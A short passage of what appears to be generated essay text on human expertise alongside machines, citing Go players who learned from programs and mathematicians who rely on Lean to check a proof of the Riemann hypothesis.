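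We can also look at what people can do without the machine. Go professionals can't consult a program during a tournament game, but their play has still improved because they learned from programs, and what they learned is now part of human skill at Go. Mathematicians can't yet confirm the Riemann proof by reading it themselves, so they rely on checking it in Lean to know that the theorem is true.
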